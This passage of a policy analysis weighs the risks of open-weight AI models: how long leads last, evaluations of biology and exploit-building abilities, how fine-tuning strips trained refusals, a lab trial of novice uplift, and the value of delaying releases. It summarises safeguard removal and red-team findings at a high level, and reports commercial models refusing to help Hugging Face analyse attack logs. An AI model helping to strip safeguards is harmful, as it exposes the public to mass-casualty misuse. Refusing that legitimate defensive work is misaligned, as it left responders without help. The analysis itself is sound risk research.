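The length of a development cycle limits how fast a lead can grow. In Burtsev's model, however fast a company's researchers are, an improvement can't feed back into research until it is part of a finished AI model. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, an initial advantage grows at most 1.5-fold every six months. A four-month lead is shorter than one such cycle, so companies would have to shorten the cycle a great deal before a lead of a few months could make much difference.

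Burtsev also shows that the loop can end on its own. As research gets harder, the reproduction number falls back below 1 unless a new approach opens up easier improvements. If progress then stops, every follower catches up, the slowest in the example after 28 months. If progress instead returns to the old pace for everyone, the gap remains. The 1.5-fold follower finishes its own acceleration 16 months behind and stays there, much as a one-off loss of chips leaves a fixed delay. It can close the gap only if copying advances takes fewer resources than discovering them.

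*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the think tank RAND, models two economic blocs over a longer period. The blocs differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and the hardware they have for it. A lead in one of these can help create a lead in the others, for example when income from AI pays for data centres. Sytsma gave the leader a temporary advantage of 3 to 24 months and ran thousands of 20-year simulations with widely varying assumptions.

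The blocs converged in only 20% to 24% of the runs. The length of the initial advantage barely affected that share, but it did affect how large the gap became. When investment adjusted quickly, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's in 46% of runs with a three-month advantage and 62% of runs with a two-year one. In 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, AI quality was self-reinforcing, meaning that a lead in AI quality increased its own growth.

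These shares reflect the structure of the model more than the world. Sytsma drew the strength of self-reinforcement evenly from a range in which five-eighths of the values are positive, so most runs had a self-reinforcing lead by assumption. Sytsma set the top of that range by assuming that only the leader automates its research. Even so, where quality was self-reinforcing, a 100-fold gap took about ten years on average to develop. In the diverging runs that never reached that gap, the leader was only about 30% richer after 20 years. Sytsma notes in a footnote that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, gaps that grow without limit would instead settle at a very large but finite size.

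History offers some support for convergence. Britain banned the export of much of its textile machinery until 1843, and other countries industrialised anyway. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a post about Sytsma's report of the same name, attributes the spread of Britain's industrial lead to underlying forces that favoured convergence. But Britain's machines didn't design better machines, so the precedent is weakest where AI speeds up AI research.

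A short lead over a well-supplied follower therefore seems unlikely to last unless the leader uses it against the follower. A short lead over a follower with few chips could grow for as long as AI keeps speeding up AI research. Rivalry between states depends on whether the follower ever catches up, but the danger from open-weight models doesn't, because even a follower that never catches up eventually reaches the leader's present level. If it then publishes the model's weights, anyone can download them.

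### Could a larger lead make things worse?

As the lead grows, the follower also gains more by stealing the leader's model. In the example, stealing it at month 12 saves a developer with plenty of chips 4 months and one with few chips 16 months. Chip restrictions therefore make theft more attractive to the developers they slow down, so the restrictions need to be combined with better security at the leading companies. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, which favours a large American lead, concedes that China could become competitive unless those companies drastically improve their security.

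Retaliation is harder to assess. Bauschard worried that Chinese leaders might act, for instance against Taiwan, before an American advantage became permanent. Sytsma simulated followers that tried to cut off the leader's supply chains and slow its research. When AI quality was self-reinforcing, followers that waited until the leader was five times as rich prevented the 100-fold gap in only 3% to 12% of cases. Strong measures at the earliest stage prevented it in about a quarter of cases. A government that believed these results would have a reason to act early, while the lead was still small and its significance unclear.

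Situational Awareness argues the opposite, that a tight race is the most dangerous situation because each side would abandon caution for fear that the other was about to get superintelligence. A larger gap is also better in Gan's model, at least for keeping agreements. If two countries agree to pause, each needs time to respond if the other secretly resumes. If the follower has as many chips as the leader, there is so little time to respond that deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Even if the follower has fewer chips, the time to respond shrinks during the pause because both sides keep adding chips. After two years, the follower could catch up in under six months instead of 12.

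But governments in Gan's model can only join the pause, monitor each other, cheat and restart development. They can't attack a chip factory or blockade an island, so we can't use the model to predict whether a larger lead would provoke a government to do either. The risk is probably greatest if restrictions seem designed to make the lead permanent, and smaller if the leader offers an agreement while the follower still has something to bargain with.

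## Whether an open-weight model could enable mass-casualty attacks

Someone who downloads a model can use all its capabilities, and its developer never sees what they ask it. The argument that this could lead to mass deaths has five premises.

1. A capable model can supply help that a person trying to kill many people would otherwise lack.
2. Anyone who downloads the model can remove the safeguards that stop it from giving that help.
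3. Help on a screen makes success in the physical world more likely. For a biological weapon, that means success in a laboratory.
4. Some people want to kill a great many others and would use the model to try.
5. Existing defences wouldn't stop enough of them.

Each premise can be partly true. The expected number of successful attacks is roughly the number of people who try multiplied by the chance that an attempt gets through every step. A model could therefore raise that number a lot by helping with the hardest step, but would raise it little by helping with a step that almost nobody fails.

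Biological weapons get most of the attention because some could spread from person to person, so one successful attack could kill far more people than the attacker could reach directly. A model can do more of a cyberattack by itself, but very few cyberattacks kill anyone.

### What downloadable models know about biology

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the biology test scores of 13 open-weight models, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Reflection's new model, Beam. One test has 100 questions about practical work with dangerous human pathogens. A model gets credit for a question only if it picks every correct statement and no incorrect one. The 13 models scored between 48% and 61% on this test, where 31% is enough to beat the median biologist answering questions from their own field.

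The five best were within one percentage point of each other, and one of them is a lighter model built to be cheap to run. So the knowledge isn't confined to one developer's flagship, and if a single company withheld its weights, most of that knowledge would still be available from other models.

Open-weight models also seem closer to the frontier in science than in hacking. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 solved about 75% of a set of hard problems in physics, chemistry and biology, compared with 83% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On a test of building exploits, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview scored 57%. The science problems are public, which may have inflated GLM-5.2's score, but the gap on exploits is much larger than the gap on science.

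Answering questions about a weapon is much easier than making one, though. Reflection AI gives a similar warning about three of its four knowledge tests, and much of what such tests cover is in textbooks and papers. Unlike a library, a model can find the relevant part, adapt it to the user's situation and suggest what went wrong. On a test of this kind of troubleshooting, Anthropic reported that Claude went from doing worse than leading experts to doing better than them within a year, but that its models couldn't yet do science by themselves at an expert's level.

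### When open weights might match Mythos 5

Developers of closed models have decided in advance how capable a model must be before they add stronger protections. Anthropic has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make known weapons, and CB-2 if it could significantly help with new weapons that might be far more destructive. In 2026 Anthropic judged that its strongest models had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a report on the models' abilities and risks, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

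Developers decide whether a model has reached a threshold by judging what it might do. Anthropic first applied its stronger protections in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help novices, although no laboratory trial had shown that it would. Such judgements rest mostly on written tests and specialists' opinions, and Anthropic competes with the open-weight developers, so outsiders have reason to want independent evidence.

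If open-weight models are as far behind in their ability to enable mass-casualty attacks as they are in general, the measured lags give a range of dates by which they would match Mythos 5.

| Lag | Where the lag comes from | Date, counting from June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Epoch AI's average | October 2026 |
| 6 months | the same average under a stricter rule | December 2026 |
| 8 to 10 months | private benchmarks | February to April 2027 |
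| 9 to 11 months | scaling01's forward-looking estimates for Mythos Preview | March to May 2027 |

The last row fits the question best because it is the only forecast. The chip shortage could push the date back further if it delays flagship models such as Kimi K4. But the table shows lags in general ability, and if the gap really is smaller in science than elsewhere, open-weight models could gain dangerous knowledge of biology earlier than the table suggests.

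The first date has already passed, and published evaluations don't settle whether any open-weight model has reached that level. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) and most of the outside testing of GLM-5.3 were about hacking. Reflection AI tested Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on biology, but it compared them with other open-weight models and with human scores, not with Mythos 5. Answering the question directly would require running the tests that convinced Anthropic on each of these models.

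Reflection AI rates Beam's effect on biological risk as "Limited", meaning that it doesn't materially add to the danger from comparable open-weight models. This comparison is reasonable for a single release, since withholding Beam would do little good if an attacker could download something equally useful. But it can miss the combined effect of many releases. If each of ten successive releases raised an attacker's chance of success by 10%, together they would multiply it by about 2.6, even though no single increase would look important.

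### Taking the safeguards off

The second premise has the strongest evidence. Gomes cites a 2025 finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that a model's safeguards can be removed in minutes with a few dozen training examples. Only one person has to do this, because they can then publish the altered copy for others to download.

Z.ai took more care than most with GLM-5.3. According to Baptista and Chen, it added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring systems run alongside the model, so a person running the weights on their own servers can leave them out. Only the trained refusals are part of the weights, and further training can remove them.

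Sometimes an attacker wouldn't need to remove a model's trained refusals. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but never refused to build an exploit when the request wasn't framed as malicious. The biology test didn't check whether the answers were right, so it doesn't show how useful they would have been. CAISI left the refusals in place for its tests and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

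Safeguards that people can remove may still prevent some harm. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) distinguishes sophisticated adversaries, who will strip a model's refusals, from opportunistic ones, whom the default refusals may deter. Deterrence seems plausible for someone acting on impulse, but less so for someone planning a biological attack, which takes months of work. A person prepared to do that work is unlikely to give up because they have to find a copy of the model with its refusals removed.

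Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to measure how dangerous a well-equipped attacker could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI researchers retrained the larger version to be as capable as possible at biology tasks relevant to weapons and at hacking. The retrained model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" level of risk in both areas. It was slightly better at biology than the open-weight models already available.

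This is much more informative than a refusal rate because it estimates what a determined user could do with the weights. But OpenAI measured test scores rather than laboratory work, and it studied a model much weaker than Kimi K3. The result also depends on the retraining methods of mid-2025, and someone who kept a copy of gpt-oss can try again with the methods and tools of 2028.

### Leaving the knowledge out

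A developer can also keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has no hidden knowledge for retraining to recover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The models knew little about the subject and did as well as models trained on unfiltered data at everything else the researchers tested. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge, for up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Earlier safeguards had failed after less than a tenth as much training.

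A serious limitation of filtering is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user gives it, for example through a search tool. A skilled user who already knows which papers to look for therefore loses less than a novice does. The filtered models were also only about one four-hundredth the size of Kimi K3. A much larger model might use the ordinary biology that remains to work out part of what is missing.

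Filtering training data probably works less well against hacking. Finding a software flaw to fix it takes nearly the same skill as finding one to attack someone, and both are close to ordinary programming. If a developer removed all the data that teaches these skills, few programmers would want the model.

Companies differ in how much they filter their training data. OpenAI filtered material on biological and chemical weapons out of the training data for gpt-oss. Reflection AI describes filters for personal data and for sexual and similar content in Beam's training data, and says it will add filters for specific kinds of harm in future training.

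Filtering also protects some specialised models, which are trained on biological data rather than mainly on human language. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* raises the concern that general AI agents could help people undo such safeguards. If so, a general model that knows little biology could still be dangerous, because it could do the programming needed to restore an ability that filtering had removed from a specialised model.

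### From the screen to the laboratory

Most public studies of the third premise have asked people to write plans or look things up, not to do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a real laboratory. The trial recruited 153 people around Boston with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025.

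Researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to a group that could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Everyone attempted five tasks that used safe materials to model the work of producing a virus. They were given goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions. The main outcome was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks.

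Four of the 77 people with AI completed the sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). These numbers are far too small to show whether AI made a difference. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with AI cutting the completion rate by about three quarters or raising it to about 2.6 times what it was without AI.

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant when the researchers counted everyone who started. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model to get a more sensitive estimate. The estimated uplift for a typical task was about 1.4-fold, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes 1, meaning no effect. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion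 rate on 21 of them. This suggests that the AI models helped people get started and get further even when they didn't finish.

The participants' experience may help explain why the models helped only modestly. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone's hands teaches a physical skill better than text does. The models often gave wrong answers to questions that needed detailed design work, and novices often can't spot mistakes that an expert can. People who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check. The AI group also found the models less helpful at the end than near the start.

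The trial had little chance of finding a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of producing a significant result if AI truly doubled the odds of success. The trial is therefore decent evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence against a smaller effect, which could matter if many people tried.

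### What the trial can't show

The novices in the trial used models such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, and had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. scaling01 estimates that Kimi K3, which anyone can now download, scores higher than GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so it is probably stronger than any model those novices used. Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not be a suitable worst-case estimate, partly because newer models are stronger and partly because people are getting better at using AI. No published trial has repeated the experiment with 2026 models.

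The trial also doesn't cover experts, because it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. A model's knowledge might help trained biologists more, since they already have the physical skills that novices lacked and can recognise a wrong answer. But they also know more to begin with, which leaves the model less to add. GovAI thinks agents could "raise the ceiling" by letting experts try many more designs. No published laboratory trial shows which effect is larger.

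In other respects the trial was easier than a real attempt. The participants didn't have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or hide what they were doing, and they practised the steps separately rather than as one continuous project. So a participant who succeeded in the trial could not necessarily have made a weapon. But a real attacker might be more determined and could take longer than eight weeks.

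The trial's result is consistent with Anthropic's judgement about Mythos 5. The trial found at most a modest benefit for novices using models from 2025, while Anthropic was writing about well-resourced attackers using a model from 2026.

### Who would try, and who would gain from a release

People who want to kill thousands and have the skill to do it are very rare. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained scientists and plenty of money, spent years in the early 1990s trying to make biological weapons but isn't known to have killed anyone with them. Its 1995 chemical attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people. In 2001, letters containing a biological agent killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that a government biodefence scientist had sent the letters.

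Aum is the best historical evidence for the fourth premise, and both sides of the argument can use it. Aum had money, scientists and years to work, and these weren't enough, so a chatbot might not have been enough either. But the cult seems to have failed partly because its members made mistakes that a capable model might have caught. Two cases in thirty years are too few to estimate how often such people appear, or how many more would try if it became easier.

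A release also matters less to people who would have got an equally good model anyway. Commey puts this into a formula. If q is how useful the model is to someone, and λ is the yearly rate at which such a person would otherwise find an adequate substitute, then the expected gain from an open release, measured t years later, is:

gain = q × e^(−λt)

Substitutes can come from theft, distillation or another company's release. In his main example, Commey sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, an illustrative value rather than a measured one. At that value, 39% of them would still lack a substitute after a year, so the release would be worth 39% of q to them on average. For a person with no other route, λ is close to zero and the release is worth all of q.

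The formula complicates the simplest version of the misuse argument. Open release adds most for people without resources, but the trial suggests that such people had trouble using the information from the models. States and large organisations could use the help better, but they also have the best chance of getting it some other way. The most worrying group is probably in between, and no trial has studied it. A lone biologist, or a small group with some training, has the laboratory skills but no realistic way to steal a closed model, so λ is low and q could be high.

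### Defences against a biological attack

An attacker has to get materials and work for a long time without anyone noticing. Some suppliers check orders and customers, and colleagues, relatives or the police may become suspicious. These obstacles are the same whether the advice comes from a model or a book. But a downloaded model removes one chance of discovery, because no company can see the attacker's questions and alert the authorities.

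Defences would be much weaker against a disease that spreads between people once it got out. COVID-19 killed millions of people even though governments knew about it within weeks and the first vaccines arrived in less than a year. So the fifth premise depends mainly on whether others stop an attacker before the release. Defenders might stop most attempts and still face an enormous loss from one they missed, which is why a small probability gets so much attention here.

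### Turning published fixes into attacks

The third premise is much easier to satisfy in a cyberattack, because the model works on the computers that the attacker wants to break into. For example, when developers fix a security flaw in an open-source program, the change is often public before users receive the new version. Somebody who studies the change can infer what the flaw was and attack people who still have the old version.

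In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published but unreleased Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Anthropic had earlier found that Mythos Preview, a restricted model, built working exploits by itself from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. So by the autumn of 2026, anyone who could download GLM-5.3 had access to an ability similar to one that a restricted model had in the spring.

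Releasing updates faster would shorten the dangerous period but not end it, because many organisations install them late. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) notes that most cyberattacks use known flaws that companies haven't yet patched. IT teams often test an update before installing it, and some updates require shutting a system down for a while.

Open-weight models have improved quickly at building exploits. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3, from July, scored 32% on ExploitBench, the exploit-building test that CAISI used for GLM-5.2. It failed to run code of its choice on the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in about half. A month later, GLM-5.3 scored 54%, against 78% for Mythos 5, according to Z.ai's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims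 GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The testers and settings differ, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber work during the official tests. But the ability to find software flaws also helps defenders. Z.ai says it has identified 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, and the projects' maintainers can now fix them.

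### From an intrusion to many deaths

A browser exploit lets an attacker into someone's computer. To kill many people, the attacker would then have to reach equipment that people's lives depend on, make it fail in a way that backups and staff can't correct, and keep it out of operation long enough. Each of these steps is hard, and the historical record suggests that most attacks stop well before the last one.

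Ransomware attacks on hospitals are the clearest case of cyberattacks that kill people. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) estimates that such attacks killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients in the United States between 2016 and 2021. Medicare mainly covers people over 65, so the total number of deaths was probably higher. If AI made these attacks ten times as common and nothing else changed, they would kill several hundred Medicare patients over a similar period. That would be a serious harm, but the deaths would come from small increases in mortality at many hospitals rather than from a single mass-casualty attack.

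Attacks on power grids have done less damage so far. Hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, and workers restored it within hours, partly by operating switches by hand. Blackouts with other causes suggest what a worse attack could do. The August 2003 blackout affected around 50 million people in North America, and a later study linked it to about 90 extra deaths in New York City. In Texas in February 2021, a blackout lasting several days in freezing weather contributed to most of the 246 deaths the state attributed to the winter storm. An attack would probably have to cause a longer blackout over a wide area, in bad weather or during a war, to kill thousands of people.

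Industrial plants have safety systems meant to shut them down before an explosion or a release of gas. In 2017 attackers got into the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant shut down and nobody was hurt, but this was one of the few known intrusions that could have led directly to deaths. Such attacks require detailed knowledge of a particular site, and much of it isn't on the internet for a model to learn.

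Intent is another obstacle. Criminals who attack hospitals want money, and mass deaths would bring them far more police attention without making them richer. Governments that can damage power grids have their own hackers, so they have little need for GLM-5.3, and they also have to expect retaliation. The remaining group is people whose goal is to kill and who have so far lacked the skill. An open-weight model would help them more with breaking into systems than with the later steps needed to cause deaths.

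The main reply is that AI agents could let one person with enough chips run many attacks at once. Utilities and hospitals now recover with help from their neighbours, but in that case the neighbours would be in trouble too. Current open-weight models aren't very good at long attacks, as GLM-5.3's three successes in 13 multi-stage tests suggest. The simulated networks that UK AISI uses for such tests also lack some of the security of a well-run real network. But closed models have recently improved a great deal at long attacks, so the weakness of open-weight models may not last.

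Hacking could also contribute to mass deaths indirectly. An attacker who used an open-weight model to steal the weights of Mythos 5 would have the help that worried Anthropic in June, without the safeguards. In Commey's formula, better hacking models raise λ for everyone who can use them, because they make a substitute easier to steal. Leading developers defend their weights much better than most hospitals defend their records, so such a theft is probably beyond a lone attacker with GLM-5.3. But it would be a more direct route to a very large number of deaths than most attacks on power grids, because the stolen model could help with a weapon that spreads by itself.

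## What a delay is worth

Delaying a dangerous open-weight model keeps attackers from using it for a while, but if nobody prepares in the meantime, the delay mostly moves the danger to a later date. Suppose a downloadable model would add a 2% chance of a catastrophic attack each year. Over 20 years that comes to 33%, and releasing the model nine months later lowers the risk over the same period only to 32%. Now suppose nine months of work on defences could remove the danger altogether. An immediate release would then expose people to a 1.5% risk while that work was under way, and a nine-month delay would avoid that risk.

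In this example, the defences matter far more than the delay, which only covers the time needed to build them. The delay matters more if attacks would come soon after a release. If the risk were 20% a year, it would be about 15% over those nine unprotected months.

### The adaptation period

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, used the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the best models gaining an ability and freely available models gaining it. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already defined adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given AI ability once it has spread to a given extent.

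Toner was arguing against people who want to keep dangerous models away from attackers indefinitely. An attacker needs a fixed level of ability, and the cost of reaching it keeps falling. She compares this to a world where bombs needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that even real nuclear controls took treaties, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation, and that governments could enforce them only because bombs need enriched uranium.

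Chips are a weaker bottleneck. Toner thinks export controls can limit how many developers build the largest clusters but are useless against someone with eight chips in a basement. So a chip restriction can lengthen the adaptation period but can't make it permanent.

In the lag formula, halving a follower's share of the leader's compute adds about three months if efficiency triples each year. Recognising a dangerous ability three months sooner would give defenders the same extra time without taking away anyone's chips. In 2025, Toner thought the period for preparing had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had warned that its models were close to doing so.

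She doubts that adaptation would be enough if AI advanced very fast. If frontier AI progressed three times as fast, nine months would bring as many new abilities as 27 months did before, and the same officials and engineers would have to prepare for all of them.

### What people can do in 4, 9 and 24 months

Toner suggests several of the steps below, though only as illustrations, since she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. The times are rough.

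| Time available | Steps that could fit |
|---|---|
| 4 months | test the new model, warn organisations about flaws it finds, install urgent updates |
| 9 months | update the software that screens DNA orders, train the operators of power grids and hospitals, run a laboratory trial |
| 24 months | stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring, replace old control systems, add vaccine factories |

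Some of the four-month work is happening. Anthropic's partners have used Mythos Preview to fix their software, and Z.ai warned organisations about flaws before it published GLM-5.3, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects flaws found with AI, checks them and passes them on to government and infrastructure defenders. The clearinghouse has begun to receive reports, but Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures on how quickly the flaws get fixed.

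Many organisations are slow at that last step. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took a median of 32 days to fix known flaws in internet-facing equipment such as firewalls, and fully fixed only about 54% of them within the year. A delay of four months gives companies plenty of time to install updates, but even 24 months may not make a company any safer if it doesn't install them.

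Screening DNA orders has a useful precedent. A team led by Microsoft found that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that DNA suppliers' screening software missed them. The team told the suppliers privately and spent about ten months with its partners developing and distributing a fix, which caught most, but not all, of the redesigned toxins. The government has moved more slowly. A 2024 US framework would have made federally funded laboratories buy from suppliers that screen their orders. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one.

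How quickly people can evaluate a model depends on the danger they are testing for. The UK's AI Security Institute published its hacking tests of GLM-5.2 about a month after the model came out. A laboratory trial takes much longer. The trial with novices ran in the summer of 2025, and its results appeared in 2026.

More time doesn't guarantee more preparation. During the 2009 flu pandemic, the US government handed out tens of millions of N95 masks from its national stockpile. It hadn't replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived more than ten years later.

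### What one more release adds

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond what attackers could already do with books, search engines, closed models and existing open-weight models. Commey credits Sayash Kapoor and colleagues with arguing that people should judge an open model against these substitutes. By this standard, the first downloadable model with a dangerous ability adds most of the risk, and later models with the same ability add much less.

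But the substitute has to be good at the same task. A model that matches a new release at finding software flaws may be much worse at using them in an attack.

Marginal risk also affects what a delay achieves. Suppose three developers would publish models with a dangerous ability in March, April and May. If the first waits six months, attackers get the ability in April instead of March, so its six-month delay holds them back by only one month. If all three publish six months late, attackers don't get it until September.

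### When withholding delays only the defenders

Commey models who has to wait when a developer keeps an AI to itself. The groups include opportunistic attackers, sophisticated adversaries such as state agencies, and defenders. The defenders are the many software maintainers and organisations that could use the AI for protection but often can't get a substitute quickly.

Sophisticated adversaries find a substitute for a withheld model at a yearly rate of λ_S, and defenders at a rate of λ_D. The key condition is λ_S > λ_D, because withholding the model then gives adversaries, on average, more time with a substitute than defenders. In the main example the rates are 0.95 and 0.70, so adversaries wait about 13 months on average and defenders about 17. If the model is equally useful to both groups, releasing it immediately therefore helps defenders more.

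The result reverses when defenders have better alternatives than adversaries. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, after a year a release adds 3.7 times as much to adversaries' ability as to defenders'.

The condition alone can't show that a developer should publish, because a given amount of help may do more harm in an attacker's hands than good in a defender's. Commey adds this difference, along with opportunistic misuse and the drawback of being unable to recall the weights, and compares four policies over 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, giving selected defenders the model first and publishing later in 31%, offering it only through a controlled service in 18%, and publishing with few safeguards in 7%.

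These shares aren't probabilities, because Commey chose the ranges to illustrate the argument. Controlled access was best in 8% of cases with narrower ranges and 32% with wider ones. The effect of opportunistic misuse is more informative. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of cases where such misuse was lowest and 38% where it was highest. How quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes mattered less. So the case for withholding depends heavily on how much harm people with few other options would do, which the laboratory trial left uncertain.

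A head start for selected defenders works only if they deploy their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the model becomes public. If defenders deploy at a yearly rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of this is:

chance = μ ÷ (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S) × τ))

The table applies the formula with λ_S = 0.95. Commey's main example has fast defenders (μ = 2.5), and the last column shows slow ones (μ = 0.5).

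| Head start | Defenders who need 5 months on average | Defenders who need 2 years on average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 50% | 13% |
| 9 months | 67% | 23% |
| 24 months | 72% | 33% |

Fast defenders gain more from a four-month delay than slow defenders gain from a 24-month delay. For the fast group, the last 15 months add only five percentage points, because by then most of them have already deployed their protection or lost the race. All of these numbers are based on illustrative rates, and nobody has measured the real ones.

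### When the delay comes from scarce chips

A chip shortage can delay several developers at once, as in the example where attackers wait until September. These developers can't end the delay by publishing the model, because they haven't been able to train it yet. But a company with plenty of chips could end the delay in a day by publishing the weights of its own frontier model, so the delay lasts only as long as the closed developers withhold their best weights.

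In Commey's terms, a shortage lowers the rate at which adversaries and defenders find substitutes, because both can use new open-weight models as substitutes. Suppose such models contribute 0.5 to each group's rate in the main example, and the shortage halves that to 0.25. The adversaries' rate falls from 0.95 to 0.70 and the defenders' from 0.70 to 0.45. On average, adversaries then wait about four and a half months longer, and defenders about nine and a half. These figures are rough because Commey's model treats the two groups' waiting times as independent, while a real release reaches everyone on the same day.

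The shortage most delays people who have no other way to get a capable model. They include small organisations trying to protect themselves, but also the lone biologist who can't steal a closed model. A government that mainly fears the biologist may find the trade worthwhile, especially if closed developers give defenders access in the meantime.

Access to closed models can fail when defenders need it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. Commercial models refused because the material contained real attack commands. A Hugging Face manager told CNBC that Anthropic's Fable 5 was one of them, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. Hugging Face finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own servers. Commey suggests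 that closed developers could set up emergency access for known responders, or that responders could keep a vetted, unpublished model on their own servers.

### What a delay costs

A chip shortage delays useful models along with dangerous ones. It also reduces competition, since customers who can download a good model don't have to accept a closed developer's price. The UK institute estimated that, at advertised prices, one long run of its hacking tests cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The low price would help both a hospital that wanted to test its own network and a criminal.

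Without good open-weight models, more organisations would depend on a few closed providers. Anthropic's customers saw the risk in June 2026, when a government order led the company to turn off its two best models. Gomes argues that cheaper closed services won't solve this, because countries without chips would then depend on foreign platforms. Gomes also cites a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. This is some evidence that people get around restrictions, but ignoring an employer's rules takes much less effort than training or smuggling a model.

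Open weights also let outside researchers examine a model directly, change it and repeat each other's experiments. Researchers needed this access to compare the biology knowledge of 13 downloadable models and to test how easily their safeguards could be removed. A chip shortage makes this research less relevant to the newest systems but doesn't end it, because nobody can withdraw the older models. A permanent ban on releases would harm this research much more, because the models available to outsiders would fall further behind every year.

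Even when the weights are public, small organisations don't get all of these benefits. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for running Kimi K3, far more than most hospitals or charities have. They would have to rent the model from another company, though they could choose which one.

### Delaying the weights instead

A developer can delay a model's open release by selling access before publishing the weights. OpenAI waited 264 days after announcing GPT-2 in 2019 to publish its largest version, while Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights after only eleven days. A wait as long as GPT-2's would give defenders almost nine months with the actual model. The wait can also be limited to models that do badly in safety tests, so it does less harm than a general shortage of chips. But it works only if every developer with a comparable model waits too.

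A developer can also weaken a model's dangerous abilities before publishing it. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model and Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. They link these changes, and Alibaba's decision not to publish Qwen4-Max, to an export-control proposal from the Chinese government. Alibaba may therefore have had more than commercial reasons for withholding its model, though other developers have continued to publish.

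### China's export-control proposal

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted technology exports. The draft would require a licence to export a model's weights if the model used at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on some measure of performance or use, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). ChinaTalk found that no released Chinese model had reached the compute threshold, but that four, including Kimi K3, had passed the size threshold. Future flagships would probably need a licence too, since Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

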